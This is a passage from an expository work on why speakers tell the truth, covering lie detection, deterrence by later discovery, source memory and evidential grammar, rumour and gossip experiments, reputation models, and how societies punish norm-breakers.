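The proportion also varies from place to place. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends rarely lie and look guilty when they do. Ella then moves to a school where many pupils lie often and skilfully. She judges people as before, but is now much easier to fool. Fricker concludes that experiments with strangers cannot show how well people detect lies in their own surroundings. Grodniewicz replies that her standard would make the question almost impossible to study, since everyone's surroundings are different. He is right, but Ella's case still shows why a high average rate of honesty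 may do little to protect a particular listener.

### Are speakers honest because listeners are vigilant?

Michaelian and Sperber agree that testimony is mostly reliable and that people are bad at recognising lies as they hear them, but they disagree about what keeps speakers honest. Michaelian argued in *In defence of gullibility* (2010) that listeners who watch a speaker for signs of dishonesty end up with beliefs no more reliable than if they had trusted her blindly. Three years later he used the same evidence against Sperber's theory of vigilance.

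He distinguishes between looking out for lies and catching them, and argues that much of the evidence for vigilance shows only that people look out for lies. The children in Mascaro and Sperber's studies, for example, already knew that a puppet was mean or a liar. They could use this information, but the studies did not test whether they could tell who was lying without it. First impressions of faces are no better as evidence that people can catch lies. People tend to trust baby-faced adults more, although there seems to be no reason to think such adults are more honest.

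Michaelian reasons that if listeners rarely catch lies but testimony is still reliable, most speakers must be honest for some other reason. He thinks the mental effort of lying is the main deterrent, though guilt and the risk of punishment also discourage it. Listeners contribute a little, because odd behaviour such as sudden nervousness makes them stop and think, but he does not believe they monitor speakers all the time.

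In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, Sperber replies that vigilance does not have to work immediately. As Grodniewicz explains it, some listeners sometimes discover a lie, usually after a delay, and the liar's reputation then suffers. A speaker who knows this has a reason to be honest even with people who would not catch her. So vigilance may help produce the rarity of lies that Michaelian offers as an alternative to it.

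Sperber also asks how a trusting listener could react to a warning sign unless he was already alert enough to notice it. Michaelian answers that a listener attentive enough to understand a speaker is also attentive enough to notice that she is behaving strangely. This part of the dispute makes little practical difference, because on either account listeners notice some signs and miss most lies.

The risk of being found out later can be enough to deter a lie, even if listeners can't recognise it on the spot. The speaker in the earlier example stood to gain 10 by lying and to lose fifteen relationships worth 75 in all, so lying would leave the speaker worse off on average if the chance of discovery exceeded 10/75, or about 13%.

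Waiting for evidence would deter a speaker from lying more than judging her by her manner would, even though it catches fewer liars, because it seldom punishes honest people. Suppose she would gain 10 by lying and lose 75 if she were shunned. If people shunned everyone they disbelieved, and were as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges, she would face a 47% risk of being shunned if she lied and a 39% risk if she told the truth. Lying would therefore add only 0.08 × 75 = 6 to her expected loss, which is less than she would gain. If people instead waited for evidence, and it exposed one lie in five and wrongly incriminated one honest speaker in fifty, lying would add 0.18 × 75 = 13.5, which is more than she would gain.

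This supports Sperber's claim that delayed discovery could keep speakers honest, but it is harder to establish that it does. Grodniewicz admits that the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that people are bad at spotting lies as they hear them. He relies partly on a 2019 analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, who combined data from 429 experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. Participants rolled a die, or did something similar, and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

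Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. Grodniewicz takes this as support for deterrence, since people who care how they appear will worry about their reputation. But the wish to be honest fits Michaelian's view just as well, because it can stop someone from lying even when nobody would find out. The experiments suggest that both influences are real, but they do not show which is stronger in ordinary conversation.

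Reputation also seems to do little to keep speakers reliable in some settings. The philosopher Joseph Shieber points to Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. The most vocal and popular of them are often unreliable, and hardly anyone goes back to check their predictions. Their false predictions are mostly errors rather than lies, but they suggest that speakers have little to fear if nobody checks what they said. Some claims, such as those about the speaker's feelings, are hard to check at any time.

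Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* points out that deterrence is also a weaker guarantee of honesty than the burden of growing a peacock's tail. A liar who is never caught goes unpunished. Michaelian suggests that trusting people by default may have worked better in small groups, where lies usually came out, than it does among people who deal with many strangers only once. A stranger may be gone by the time her lie is discovered.

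## How do people keep track of where information came from?

A listener who finds out that he has believed a lie can blame the liar only if he remembers who told him. If he discovers 40% of the lies he hears but can name the speaker for only half of those, a liar's risk of being caught (d in the earlier formula) is only 0.2. If he never remembers who told him anything, the risk is zero, however many lies he discovers. He may also blame an honest speaker for someone else's lie.

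### Working out a source from memory

Psychologists call the process of deciding where a memory came from source monitoring. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account in 1993. *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013) explains that "source" means the conditions in which someone acquired a memory, such as the place, the time, who else was there, and whether they saw or heard it.

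Memories do not seem to come with a label naming their source, so people have to infer it from whatever else they remember. In a typical experiment, people see, hear or imagine a series of items and later say which ones they have encountered before, and how. Remembering how is harder, because a vague sense of familiarity is enough to recognise an item but not to identify its source. People's mistakes show what they use as evidence. Those who had only imagined a rabbit were more likely to say they had seen a picture of one if they had also seen a picture of a bunny. Those who had imagined a baseball bat made the same mistake after seeing a picture of the animal called a bat. In the same way, someone who hears a story from an unreliable neighbour and reads a similar one in a newspaper may later attribute the neighbour's details to the newspaper.

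### Why remember the occasion at all?

People usually keep their conclusions and forget how they reached them, which saves storage, so it is puzzling that they also remember particular events. In *Why do we remember?*, Mahr and Csibra (2018) propose that they do so largely to justify what they tell others. In one of their examples, John and Jenny are out walking and Jenny worries that they left the oven on. John says, "I remember that we turned it off." This reassures her more than "we turned it off" would, because he is claiming firsthand knowledge and accepting the blame if he is wrong.

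A speaker can also pass responsibility for a claim to its source. If Hanna says that Mary told her Mark was not at the party, Hanna is responsible only for reporting Mary correctly, and Mary is responsible for the claim about Mark. This works only if the listener can reach Mary. An AI answer can leave out its source or name the wrong one, and then the listener has nobody to ask. Details such as who else was present also help to hold a speaker to account, because the listener can check them.

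Mahr and Csibra disagree with psychologists who think that people remember past events mainly because the same ability lets them imagine future ones. They point out that some people with amnesia have lost their memory of past events but still make sensible decisions about the future. Someone planning a trip to the swimming pool needs to know that there is usually a queue, but he doesn't need to remember his last visit. They also cite the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, who points out that people care about the difference between seeing something and being told it even when an expert's word is more reliable than their own eyes. This suggests that the distinction matters for what people can vouch for in conversation as well as for getting things right.

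If Mahr and Csibra are right, people should remember sources better when they expect an argument. *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children* tested this with 160 three- and four-year-olds, who had either seen an object for themselves or heard about it from the experimenter. When they expected their conversation partner to disagree, all but the English-speaking three-year-olds remembered the source better if they had seen the object than if they had heard about it. Expecting disagreement did not affect their memory of what the object looked like. This supports the theory, but the advantage was for what the children had seen themselves, and catching a liar depends on remembering what other people said.

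Mahr and Csibra concede that people seldom use their memories in this way. When people learn that someone is untrustworthy, they mostly trust her less from then on, without reconsidering what she has already told them. When experimenters mislead witnesses about an event and then warn them about the misinformation, the warning usually removes only part of its effect. So people may go on believing some of a liar's earlier lies even after they have exposed her.

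Memory also changes to fit what people have said in public. In a 2016 study, Cochran and others secretly altered witnesses' reports of a crime. The witnesses often failed to notice, and their memories shifted towards the altered version. Mahr and Csibra expect this because speakers are more convincing when they keep to their story, but these changes make memory a worse record of who said what.

### Languages that mark the source

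About a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers showing whether the speaker saw something, inferred it or heard about it. In Turkish, a speaker has to choose between two verb endings whenever she describes a past event. *Evidentials and cognition* gives a simple pair:

- *Ali geldi* means that Ali came, and that the speaker knows this directly.
- *Ali gelmiş* also means that Ali came, but the speaker heard about it or worked it out.

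A Turkish speaker who says *geldi* ("came") when she has only heard about Ali's arrival has misrepresented her evidence, even if he did come. English speakers can add "apparently" or "I hear", but their grammar doesn't require it. The Turkish ending *-miş* is still ambiguous. A speaker who uses it to say that someone had a large breakfast may have heard about the meal, seen the remains on the table or been surprised by it. If she heard about it, the ending doesn't identify who told her.

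Tosun and colleagues tested whether having to mark the source helps people remember it. Their volunteers read 30 sentences, half in a firsthand form and half in a secondhand form, which in English contained a word such as "reportedly". The volunteers believed the experiment was about reading speed, but five minutes later they took a surprise test of which sentences they had read and in which form. The table shows how often they remembered a recognised sentence as firsthand.

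| Group | Firsthand sentences | Secondhand sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 21 English speakers | 62% | 34% |
| 26 Turkish speakers | 65% | 58% |
| 29 Turkish speakers who also knew English, tested in Turkish | 67% | 60% |

The Turkish speakers called most sentences firsthand whichever form they had read, so they could barely tell the two apart, although Tosun and colleagues conclude that Turkish speakers give priority to firsthand information. The gap between the columns is 7 percentage points for each Turkish-speaking group and 28 for the English speakers. Mistaking hearsay for eyewitness knowledge is especially harmful because it removes the original speaker from the record. The comparison is not quite fair to Turkish, since "reportedly" is an extra word and easier to notice than a verb ending. The groups also differed in age and education.

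Studies of children have had mixed results. Turkish-speaking four-year-olds remembered sources correctly 40% of the time in one study, compared with 24% for English-speaking children in another. Tosun and Vaid report in *Evidentiality in discourse* that this difference had disappeared by age six. Korean also has evidentials, which make speakers show what kind of evidence they have, but Korean children did no better than English-speaking ones at keeping track of how they knew something. There is little sign that evidentials improve anyone's memory for sources in the long run.

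Some of these markers may have as much to do with commitment as with evidence. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech's *From source of information to speaker commitments* discusses the ending *-mi* in the Quechuan languages of South America. Linguists traditionally took *-mi* to mean that the speaker had direct evidence, but more recent work on two of these languages suggests that it instead shows the speaker is claiming authority on the matter or making a forceful assertion.

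### Do people remember cheats?

Some psychologists have suggested that people evolved a special memory for the faces of cheats. In 2009 Axel Buchner, Raoul Bell and colleagues tested memory for faces separately from memory for what each person had done. They showed people faces with short descriptions of cheating, trustworthy or neutral behaviour, and later showed them the same faces mixed with new ones. People recognised the cheats' faces no better than the others. But when they did recognise a face, they remembered the person's behaviour better if it was cheating. This memory is more useful, because recognising a cheat's face doesn't warn you unless you also remember what the person did.

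In later experiments, Bell and colleagues found that people remembered behaviour better when it clashed with the impression the face gave, for example when a pleasant-looking person cheated. The advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to remember surprises, and it may shrink where cheating is common. Mahr and Csibra also cite a 2014 study by Bell and others in which people remembered cheating well when they had lost by it but easily forgot it when they had gained. The victim of a lie is therefore likely to remember the liar, but people who benefited from the lie may be poor witnesses.

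### Believing a claim after losing its source

A listener may reject a claim because he distrusts the speaker, then come to believe it once he no longer connects it with her. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that they attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trustworthy sources changed more opinions, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. People had mostly stopped thinking of the source when they thought of the claim, rather than forgotten it.

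The sleeper effect does not always appear. In 2004, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín combined the results of many experiments and found that the effect was stronger when people learned that the source was unreliable after receiving the message. Unfortunately, people usually hear a lie before someone exposes the liar.

Repetition makes a claim more believable too. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how true various plausible statements were, on three occasions two weeks apart. Statements that came up each time gained credibility, whether true or false, while new ones did not. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this happened even with statements that contradicted what people already knew. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A listener who remembers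 hearing the claim three times from the same person has no reason to believe it more, but if he remembers only that it sounds familiar, a liar can gain credibility by repeating it.

### "A friend of a friend"

Sources also get lost when people pass information on. Altay, Claidière and Mercier note in *It happened to a friend of a friend* (2020) that rumours among soldiers or colleagues about their own working lives are nearly always true. These rumours tend to come with a named source, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked." Listeners can judge whether John would know, and blame him if he is wrong. False rumours are more often attributed to "everybody" or to a well-placed friend of a friend. In 1969 a false rumour spread through the French town of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from fitting rooms. People said they had heard it from, for instance,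 a friend whose father was a policeman on the case.

When people retell a rumour that cites a well-placed source, such as a policeman, they usually shorten the chain and keep the source two steps away. If they reported the chain accurately, the source would move one step further away with each retelling. Altay and colleagues asked 694 people to read a rumour and type what they would tell their best friend. Among those who mentioned a well-placed source, 70% put it two steps away, however long the chain had been in the version they read. Only 3% of people made up a well-placed source when the rumour had none, but 37% left one out when it was there.

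In a simulation where each person hears the rumour from only one other, the policeman disappears from it after a few retellings. But people often hear a rumour several times, and the attribution can then survive. In the experiments, a person who heard the friend-of-a-friend version had about a 45% chance of passing it on in that form. If everyone hears the rumour from two people, each such version leads to 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 new ones on average, and the attribution slowly dies out. With three people the figure is 1.35, and the attribution persists.

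The rumour is somewhat more convincing when the policeman is two steps away from the speaker. In one experiment, people rated its credibility 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.4 when it came from just "a friend" and 3.3 when the chain was one step longer. A repeat of the experiment found smaller differences. A speaker could be even more convincing if she said her own father was the policeman, but her friends might know that he isn't. Altay and colleagues suspect that people cite a friend of a friend because it makes a rumour plausible without exposing them to much blame if it is false. The experiments used imaginary situations, so they show what people say they would do when nothing is at stake.

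### Long chains and repeated witnesses

Sperber and colleagues argue that a listener should trust a claim less the more people it has passed through, even if each of them had good reason to trust the one before. Suppose each person passes on a claim correctly nine times out of ten, and nobody later corrects the mistakes. Even if the original source was right, the chance that the claim is still intact after five links is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. After seven links it is below one half. If people have left out links so that the chain seems to have only two, a listener who does the same calculation will get 0.81.

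Hearing a claim from many people helps only if they came to believe it independently. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a witness is nine times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second, independent witness raises them to 81 to 1. But if ten people repeat what a single witness told them, the odds are still 9 to 1, because all ten would say the same thing even if the witness were wrong. A listener who mistook them for ten independent witnesses would put the odds at about 3.5 billion to 1.

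Ten people who repeat one witness's claim could add to the evidence if each had checked for himself that the witness was reliable. Sperber and colleagues think this is unusual, because people's reasons for trusting a source are seldom more independent than their reasons for believing the claim. They suggest that people may notice the problem when it is obvious, as it often is in face-to-face conversation, but miss it when a claim has spread through a whole population. Some claims have no identifiable source, and people accept them and pass them on only because others do.

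Reputations can spread in the same way. In a small group, many people have dealt with John themselves and can compare their experiences to judge whether he is a liar, but in a large group, most of the people who call him a liar may never have met him.

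## How does gossip spread the news that someone lied?

Those people depend on gossip, in which a sender tells a receiver about a target who is absent or doesn't know what the other two are saying. Gossip doesn't have to be unkind or untrue. A customer who warns her sister about a dishonest builder is gossiping, and so is a colleague who praises someone behind his back.

The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in 1963 that gossip holds groups together and maintains their morals. People who complain to each other about a liar are also agreeing that lying is wrong. The psychologist Robin Dunbar compares gossip to the grooming that monkeys and apes use to maintain friendships. He thinks gossip bonds the people who talk and lets them learn who is a free rider, someone who takes from others and gives nothing back.

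Gluckman and Dunbar both describe gossip as good for the group, and a group usually gains more from true gossip than from false. Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity*, accept that gossip has these uses but emphasise competition. A good reputation brings people food, mates, protection and care, so people can get more of these by damaging a rival's reputation, with false gossip as well as true.

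Dorothy Holland and Margaret Eisenhart's 1990 ethnographic study of American college women includes an example. A student called Rosalind said that another woman wanted her boyfriend and kept telling him that other men had phoned Rosalind or picked her up. Rosalind said that nobody had phoned. She could hear some of this through the wall when the woman visited the room next door and talked about her. If Rosalind was right, the woman was using lies to persuade the boyfriend that Rosalind was the liar. But Rosalind's story is also gossip about a rival, and the other woman might have told it differently.

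### Gossip in everyday life

In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) followed 309 Dutch adults for ten days to find out what people gossip about from day to day. Four times a day, participants received a text message asking whether they had recently told someone, or heard from someone, about a person who was absent or unaware of the conversation. The researchers avoided the word "gossip" because of its negative connotations. In about three-quarters of the 5,284 reports they collected, the person gossiping knew the information first-hand.

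Negative gossip (36%) was only slightly more common than positive gossip (33%), and the rest was neutral. In 14.8% of the reports, the target had broken a social norm, whether by lying or by any other misconduct. That is about 780 reports, or two or three per person over the ten days. The study did not count lies separately, but about three in five reports contained information relevant to the target's trustworthiness.

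Participants in the study by Dores Cruz and colleagues believed nearly all the gossip they received. They rated 63% of it as definitely true, and their average rating was 6.4 out of 7. A conflict of interest between the sender and the target explained only about 1% of the variation in belief, though it ought to make a listener suspicious. Hearing the same thing from more people did not change how much they believed it. The researchers could not check whether the gossip was true, so their results don't show whether it deserved this much trust.

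Participants mostly gossiped with people they liked about people they liked less. On a scale from 0 to 100, they valued their relationship with the other gossiper at 71 and with the target at 48. When the gossip was about a broken norm, they valued the target about 21 points less than in other gossip, and thought the receiver valued the target less too. This protects the sender, because a receiver who doesn't much like the target is unlikely to tell her who complained. So news of a lie probably first reaches people who already have doubts about the liar, and her close friends, whom she could deceive most easily, may hear it last.

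Dores Cruz and colleagues examined 335 reports of gossip about the trustworthiness of people whom the participants had rated before the ten days began. The less trustworthy the gossip made someone seem, the less the receiver valued her compared with that earlier rating. Receivers were also less willing to help her and more inclined to avoid her. They were not clearly more inclined to confront her, so people may avoid her without her finding out what they have heard or getting a chance to reply. However, participants reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they acted on them. Some may also have come to think less of her for other reasons during the study.

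### Can gossip replace seeing for yourself?

Biologists call this pattern of helping and avoiding indirect reciprocity. If Ann helps Ben and Carl hears about it, Carl becomes more willing to help Ann, although she has never done anything for him. If Ann cheats Ben, Carl becomes less willing. So Ann has a reason to treat Ben well even if she will never meet him again. In an extreme case mentioned in *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022), some societies tolerate stealing from families with bad reputations.

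Carl seldom sees what Ann does, so somebody has to tell him. *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007) tested whether gossip could replace direct observation. In the experiment, 126 students in 14 groups of nine decided whether to give money to one another. Sometimes a donor saw a record of the other player's past actions, and sometimes a comment from a third player. Two of these comments translate as "generous player" and "nasty miser", according to a newspaper account quoted in *facts are no match for gossip* (Bownds, 2007).

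Most comments were accurate, and donors gave more after praise than after criticism. But comments influenced donors even when the donors could also see the record. "They even reacted on it if they knew better," Sommerfeld told Reuters, in a report carried by the NZ Herald. A false comment might therefore outweigh evidence the listener already has.

Several comments might be safer to rely on than one. In a second experiment, reported in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (2008), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski had 132 students play a similar game. Giving cost a donor €1.25 and brought the recipient €2. After six rounds, students saw the full records of other players and wrote comments of up to 50 characters about them. Each donor then decided three times whether to give to the same recipient, without knowing it was the same person. Donors decided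 once based on the full record, once on a single comment and once on three comments by different people. The table shows the share of donors who gave, calculated from the lines the researchers fitted to their results.

| Times the recipient had given, out of six | Full record | One comment | Three comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 6 | 80% | 75% | 84% |

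Three comments led donors to distinguish between generous and stingy players more sharply than the full record did. They also made donors less generous overall, since only recipients who had given every time did better with the comments than with the full record.

Donors also saw mixtures of good and bad comments that the experimenters had chosen, and they tended to follow the majority. If most people describe a liar accurately, a friend who praises her may therefore do little harm. But the students who wrote comments in this experiment had no reason to lie, because they never played against the people they wrote about.

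The prospect of gossip can also change people's behaviour. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019), in *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put 240 students into groups of three. The first player divided 100 units of money with the second, and later depended on the third to entrust money to him. First players gave away 53 units on average when they knew the third player would see the second player's opinion of them, and 43 when they knew she would not. Only 80 people played this role, so the evidence for a difference is fairly weak.

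Gossip can give a good reputation to someone who was generous only under pressure. In half of the groups, the second player could reject the division and leave both players with nothing. When gossip was possible, dividers who had faced this threat later returned 23% of the money that the third player's trust had brought them, compared with 39% for those who had not faced it.

### When the gossip is a lie

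Olivier Morin's objection that gossip is itself testimony applies to all of this. A liar may, for example, accuse an honest person before that person accuses her. Many of the experiments in which gossip improved behaviour avoided this problem. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* points out that in some of them, players knew that others might gossip about them, but no one did.

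Most players who gossip tell the truth if they have no reason to lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) describes an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which 75% of messages were truthful, 7% were false and the rest were unclear. In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) studied 320 players and made some of the gossipers compete with each other. Lies made up a sizeable minority of messages and were twice as common under competition.

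Even so, the lies had no discernible effect on how much players trusted one another. This may be because most of them were exaggerations that made a cheat sound worse, or a good partner better, than he was. Such exaggerations still point the receiver towards the right decision. In an earlier experiment by Fonseca and Peters (2018), errors that the researchers put into the messages reduced cooperation, but the players' own lies did not.

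Other lies are meant to mislead. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, worked out when a gossiper gains by telling them. Their answer depends on fitness interdependence, which is how far one person's chances of surviving and having children rise or fall with another's. In their model, a gossiper does better by being honest when

(r × R) + (t × T) > 0

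where R and T are how much better off the receiver and the target will be if she tells the truth rather than lies. Her stakes in the two of them are r and t. A stake of 0.5 means that she gains half a unit whenever the other person gains one, and a negative stake means that she gains when the other person loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gossiper who tells the truth makes the receiver better off by 4. The truth makes the target worse off by 10 if she is a liar, but better off by 10 if she is honest and the gossiper would otherwise slander her.

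| The gossiper | The target | Sum | What the gossiper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the receiver who barely knows the target | Liar | (0.5 × 4) − (0.1 × 10) = 1 | Warns the receiver |
| Friend of the receiver and sister of the target | Liar | (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 10) = −3 | Covers up the lie |
| Stranger to the receiver and rival of the target | Honest | (0 × 4) − (0.2 × 10) = −2 | Slanders the target |

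The same woman could be in each of the three rows on different days, so her general reputation for honesty is a poor guide to whether her gossip about a particular person is true. In the model, she knows the truth and always says something, the receiver believes her, and nobody punishes her for lying. These assumptions favour dishonesty. Outside the model, for example, a sister who cannot bring herself to lie could keep quiet.

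### How listeners judge gossip

Listeners can doubt gossip, and Hess and Hagen ran four experiments to test which clues make them more or less inclined to believe it.

In one study, students believed gossip less when the speaker had a motive to lie. The 151 German students imagined that a colleague, Frau Hauser, said Frau Schreiber had been arrested for shoplifting. They rated their belief at 5.8 out of 10 on average, but 4.9 if they knew that the two women were competing for the same promotion.

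People believed gossip more when it came from more witnesses. Other students imagined hearing that a colleague had made advances to the company president at a party. They rated their belief in the story 4.8 out of 9 with one witness and 7.0 with four. Belief also depended on whether the witnesses were independent. In a similar story with two gossipers, belief was lowest (4.8 out of 10) when the second only repeated what the first had said. It was 5.6 when the second was a close friend of the first who claimed to have seen the event herself, and 6.3 when she was a witness who was not a close friend. People therefore discount repeated testimony somewhat, at least when someone tells them who heard it from whom.

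When 187 students read invented gossip about celebrities, repetition alone made it slightly more believable, and only to students who found it uninteresting. People believed gossip slightly less when they learned facts that suggested an innocent explanation, for example that a colleague at a party was friendly and talkative with everyone.

The experiment with several witnesses seems to conflict with the Dutch study, in which the number of sources made no difference, possibly because the Dutch participants usually heard gossip from someone they liked and already believed it almost completely, so extra witnesses could add little. The students in the experiments, by contrast, knew only what Hess and Hagen told them. Their answers show that people consider sources' motives and independence relevant, but the experiments couldn't test whether people can tell true gossip from false, because all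 the gossip was made up.

If independent witnesses are more convincing, it might help to let people ask for a second opinion. It might also help if gossipers had a bond with their listeners that they didn't want to spoil. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested both ideas with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with a partner. If both cooperated, each earned 1,500 forints, and if neither did, each earned 500. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 2,000.

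From the sixth round, players could also send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and score how much they trusted everyone. A player earned more if the average trust score she received was above that of five rivals, and less if it was below, so she had a reason to make those rivals look bad. Some players could ask for a second opinion about the person being gossiped about. Others could reply to a gossiper with gossip of their own, which was meant to create a bond between the two.

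Cooperation rose from 39% to 52% when gossip began, but fell to 30% by the last round. It averaged 31% among players who could ask for second opinions, 40% among those who could reply and 42% among those who could do neither. Players sent more negative gossip about their rivals. Second opinions prevented this when little money depended on reputation, but not when more did. Yet cooperation was higher when more money depended on reputation (44% versus 32%), so the wish to look good may have mattered more than the accuracy of the gossip.

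This is evidence against relying on second opinions, but it is weaker evidence about bonds, because exchanging two faces with an anonymous stranger is not much like a friendship. A gossiper who misled a real friend would have more to lose.

### True gossip can mislead too

Some gossip is true but gives a false impression. Testori and colleagues simulated a population whose members met in pairs, chose whether to cooperate, and then gossiped about their previous partner. Prosocial gossipers always told the truth. Selfish gossipers always said that their partner had cheated. Others gossiped to vent their feelings, so they complained about partners who had cheated them and said nothing about the rest.

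Suppose someone cooperates half the time, and you have seen him do so in five out of ten meetings. If you then hear prosocial gossip about ten more meetings, you will probably hear of five good ones and five bad ones, so your opinion of him won't change. People who are venting will tell you only about the five bad ones. You will then know of five good meetings and ten bad ones, and he will seem to cooperate only a third of the time. If selfish gossips report all ten meetings as bad, he will seem to cooperate only a quarter of the time.

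In the simulation, selfish gossip and venting both reduced cooperation because they lowered people's opinions of one another. When partners met at random, prosocial gossip did no better than first-hand experience alone. Whether prosocial gossip helped at all depended on how willing people were to cooperate at the start. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The simulated people also believed every gossiper equally, while real listeners can learn to ignore a colleague who complains about everyone.

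### What keeps gossipers honest?

Odouard and Price asked what would make people describe each other truthfully, which most models assume they do. In their basic model, people meet in random pairs and decide whether to help each other. The helper loses something, but the other person gains more. Afterwards each marks the other as good or bad, and each person's next partner sees that mark.

Everyone begins by following a rule called stern judging. They help people with a good mark and refuse to help people with a bad one. They give a good mark to anyone who does the same and a bad mark to anyone who doesn't. A simpler rule would give good marks only for helping, but then people who refused to help a cheat would get the same mark as cheats.

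Cooperation soon becomes universal under stern judging, but honest marking is unstable for two reasons:

1. The marks a player gives have no effect on what he earns. Someone who calls everyone good does just as well as an honest judge, so nothing stops such people from becoming more common.
2. When everyone helps, nobody has a bad mark. People who would refuse to help a cheat then look the same as people who would help anyone, and if the second kind take over, cheats can exploit them.

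Odouard and Price solve the first problem by adding observers, who watch some of the players and give a bad mark to anyone who marks a partner wrongly or not at all. Other observers may be watching that observer in turn. Occasional mistakes solve the second problem. They leave a few people with bad marks even in a cooperative population, so everyone sometimes has to show how they treat someone with a bad mark. With both changes, honest marking and cooperation can resist every other strategy if helping is valuable enough and mistakes are not too common.

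Their formulas also imply that observers can check too much. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3, that mistakes lead to the wrong treatment 5% of the time, and that later gains count as much as immediate ones. If observers watch one player in ten, a player who gives a false mark loses 0.27 on average, and one who refuses to help a deserving partner loses 1.40. If observers watch half the players, a player who gives a false mark loses 0.90, but one who refuses to help gains 0.10. This happens because players have only one mark at a time, so an observer's opinion of what someone said replaces the record of what he did.

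The model assumes that the population is infinitely large, that almost everyone already follows the rule, and that observers can see everything that led up to a mark. Dutch gossipers mostly talked to one other person, usually someone they liked, so there was seldom a third person to observe them. But a receiver who later learns the truth could take the observer's place by telling others that the gossiper lied.

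## What happens to people who are caught lying?

When people discover a lie, they usually trust the liar less. They may also laugh at her, avoid her, fine her or even attack her. Each of these sanctions takes away something she wants to keep, so none can deter a speaker with nothing to lose, and an AI system may be such a speaker.

### From lost trust to violence

Listeners lose little by withdrawing trust, and one falsehood can be enough to make them do it. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier ran four experiments with more than 3,600 people for *Why do so few people share fake news?* (2022). A source that shared one false story among true ones lost more trust than a source gained by sharing one true story among false ones. Most participants also said they would want money to share a false story, even one that suited their politics. Someone who shares false news may believe it, so the participants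 were penalising unreliability whether or not it came from dishonesty, which is the crude check that Mercier defended against Morin.

Harsher sanctions need more people, or more effort. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist, analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in southern Africa, for a 2005 study of how people enforce norms. Most of the punishment she found was talk, from joking to harsh criticism. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, give examples of the whole range from other societies:

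- **Ridicule.** A Comanche informant said that people knew of no harm in marrying a relative, but didn't want others to make fun of them.
- **Exclusion.** In Tenganan, a village on Bali, anyone who married an outsider had to leave for good. The exiles formed a small village of their own just outside the main gate.
- **Fines.** Among the Iban of Borneo, a man who seduced his friend's wife and then killed the friend owed the dead man's family two valuable old jars. If he didn't pay, he and his descendants became their slaves.
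- **Violence.** In the Ganda kingdom in East Africa, the penalty for incest was death, and the offender's own clan would not protect him.

For their main analysis, Garfield and colleagues searched written accounts of 131 mostly non-industrial societies for punishment of adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules. Neither this analysis nor the examples above cover lying. They found that punishment through reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that didn't store food. Material penalties were more common in societies that did store food, and execution was somewhat more common in those with ranks or classes. One plausible reason is that people without stored food have little to pay a fine with. If lying follows the same pattern, a liar in a foraging band mostly risks her reputation, but the study did not test this.

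The primatologist Richard Wrangham, drawing on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, suggests that men in early human groups conspired to kill other men who were too domineering. Their argument is about bullies rather than liars, but if they are right, a reputation for antisocial behaviour could have got a man killed, even if it was based on a false accusation.

People don't treat every lie as an offence, and sometimes they admire one. In *Lying, Honor, and Contradiction* (1976), the anthropologist Michael Gilsenan described a village in northern Lebanon where young men would make a friend believe a false story and then announce the trick in triumph, and the friend lost face. Discovery doesn't deter this kind of lie, because the liar reveals it himself. Other lies in the same village could still be shameful, so the number of lies people tell is a poor guide to the number they would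 punish.

### Who does the punishing?

A victim may be too weak to punish a liar, or may never deal with her again, so liars have more to fear if other people may punish them too. Punishment by someone the offence did not harm is called third-party punishment, and anthropologists disagree about how common it is.

Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield looked for third-party punishment among the Mentawai, who grow crops on islands off Sumatra in Indonesia. They studied 444 offences, such as theft and adultery, and found no cases of it. According to IAST's *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?* (2023), the offender's clan paid the victim's clan for most offences. When an offender refused to pay, only the victim ever punished him.

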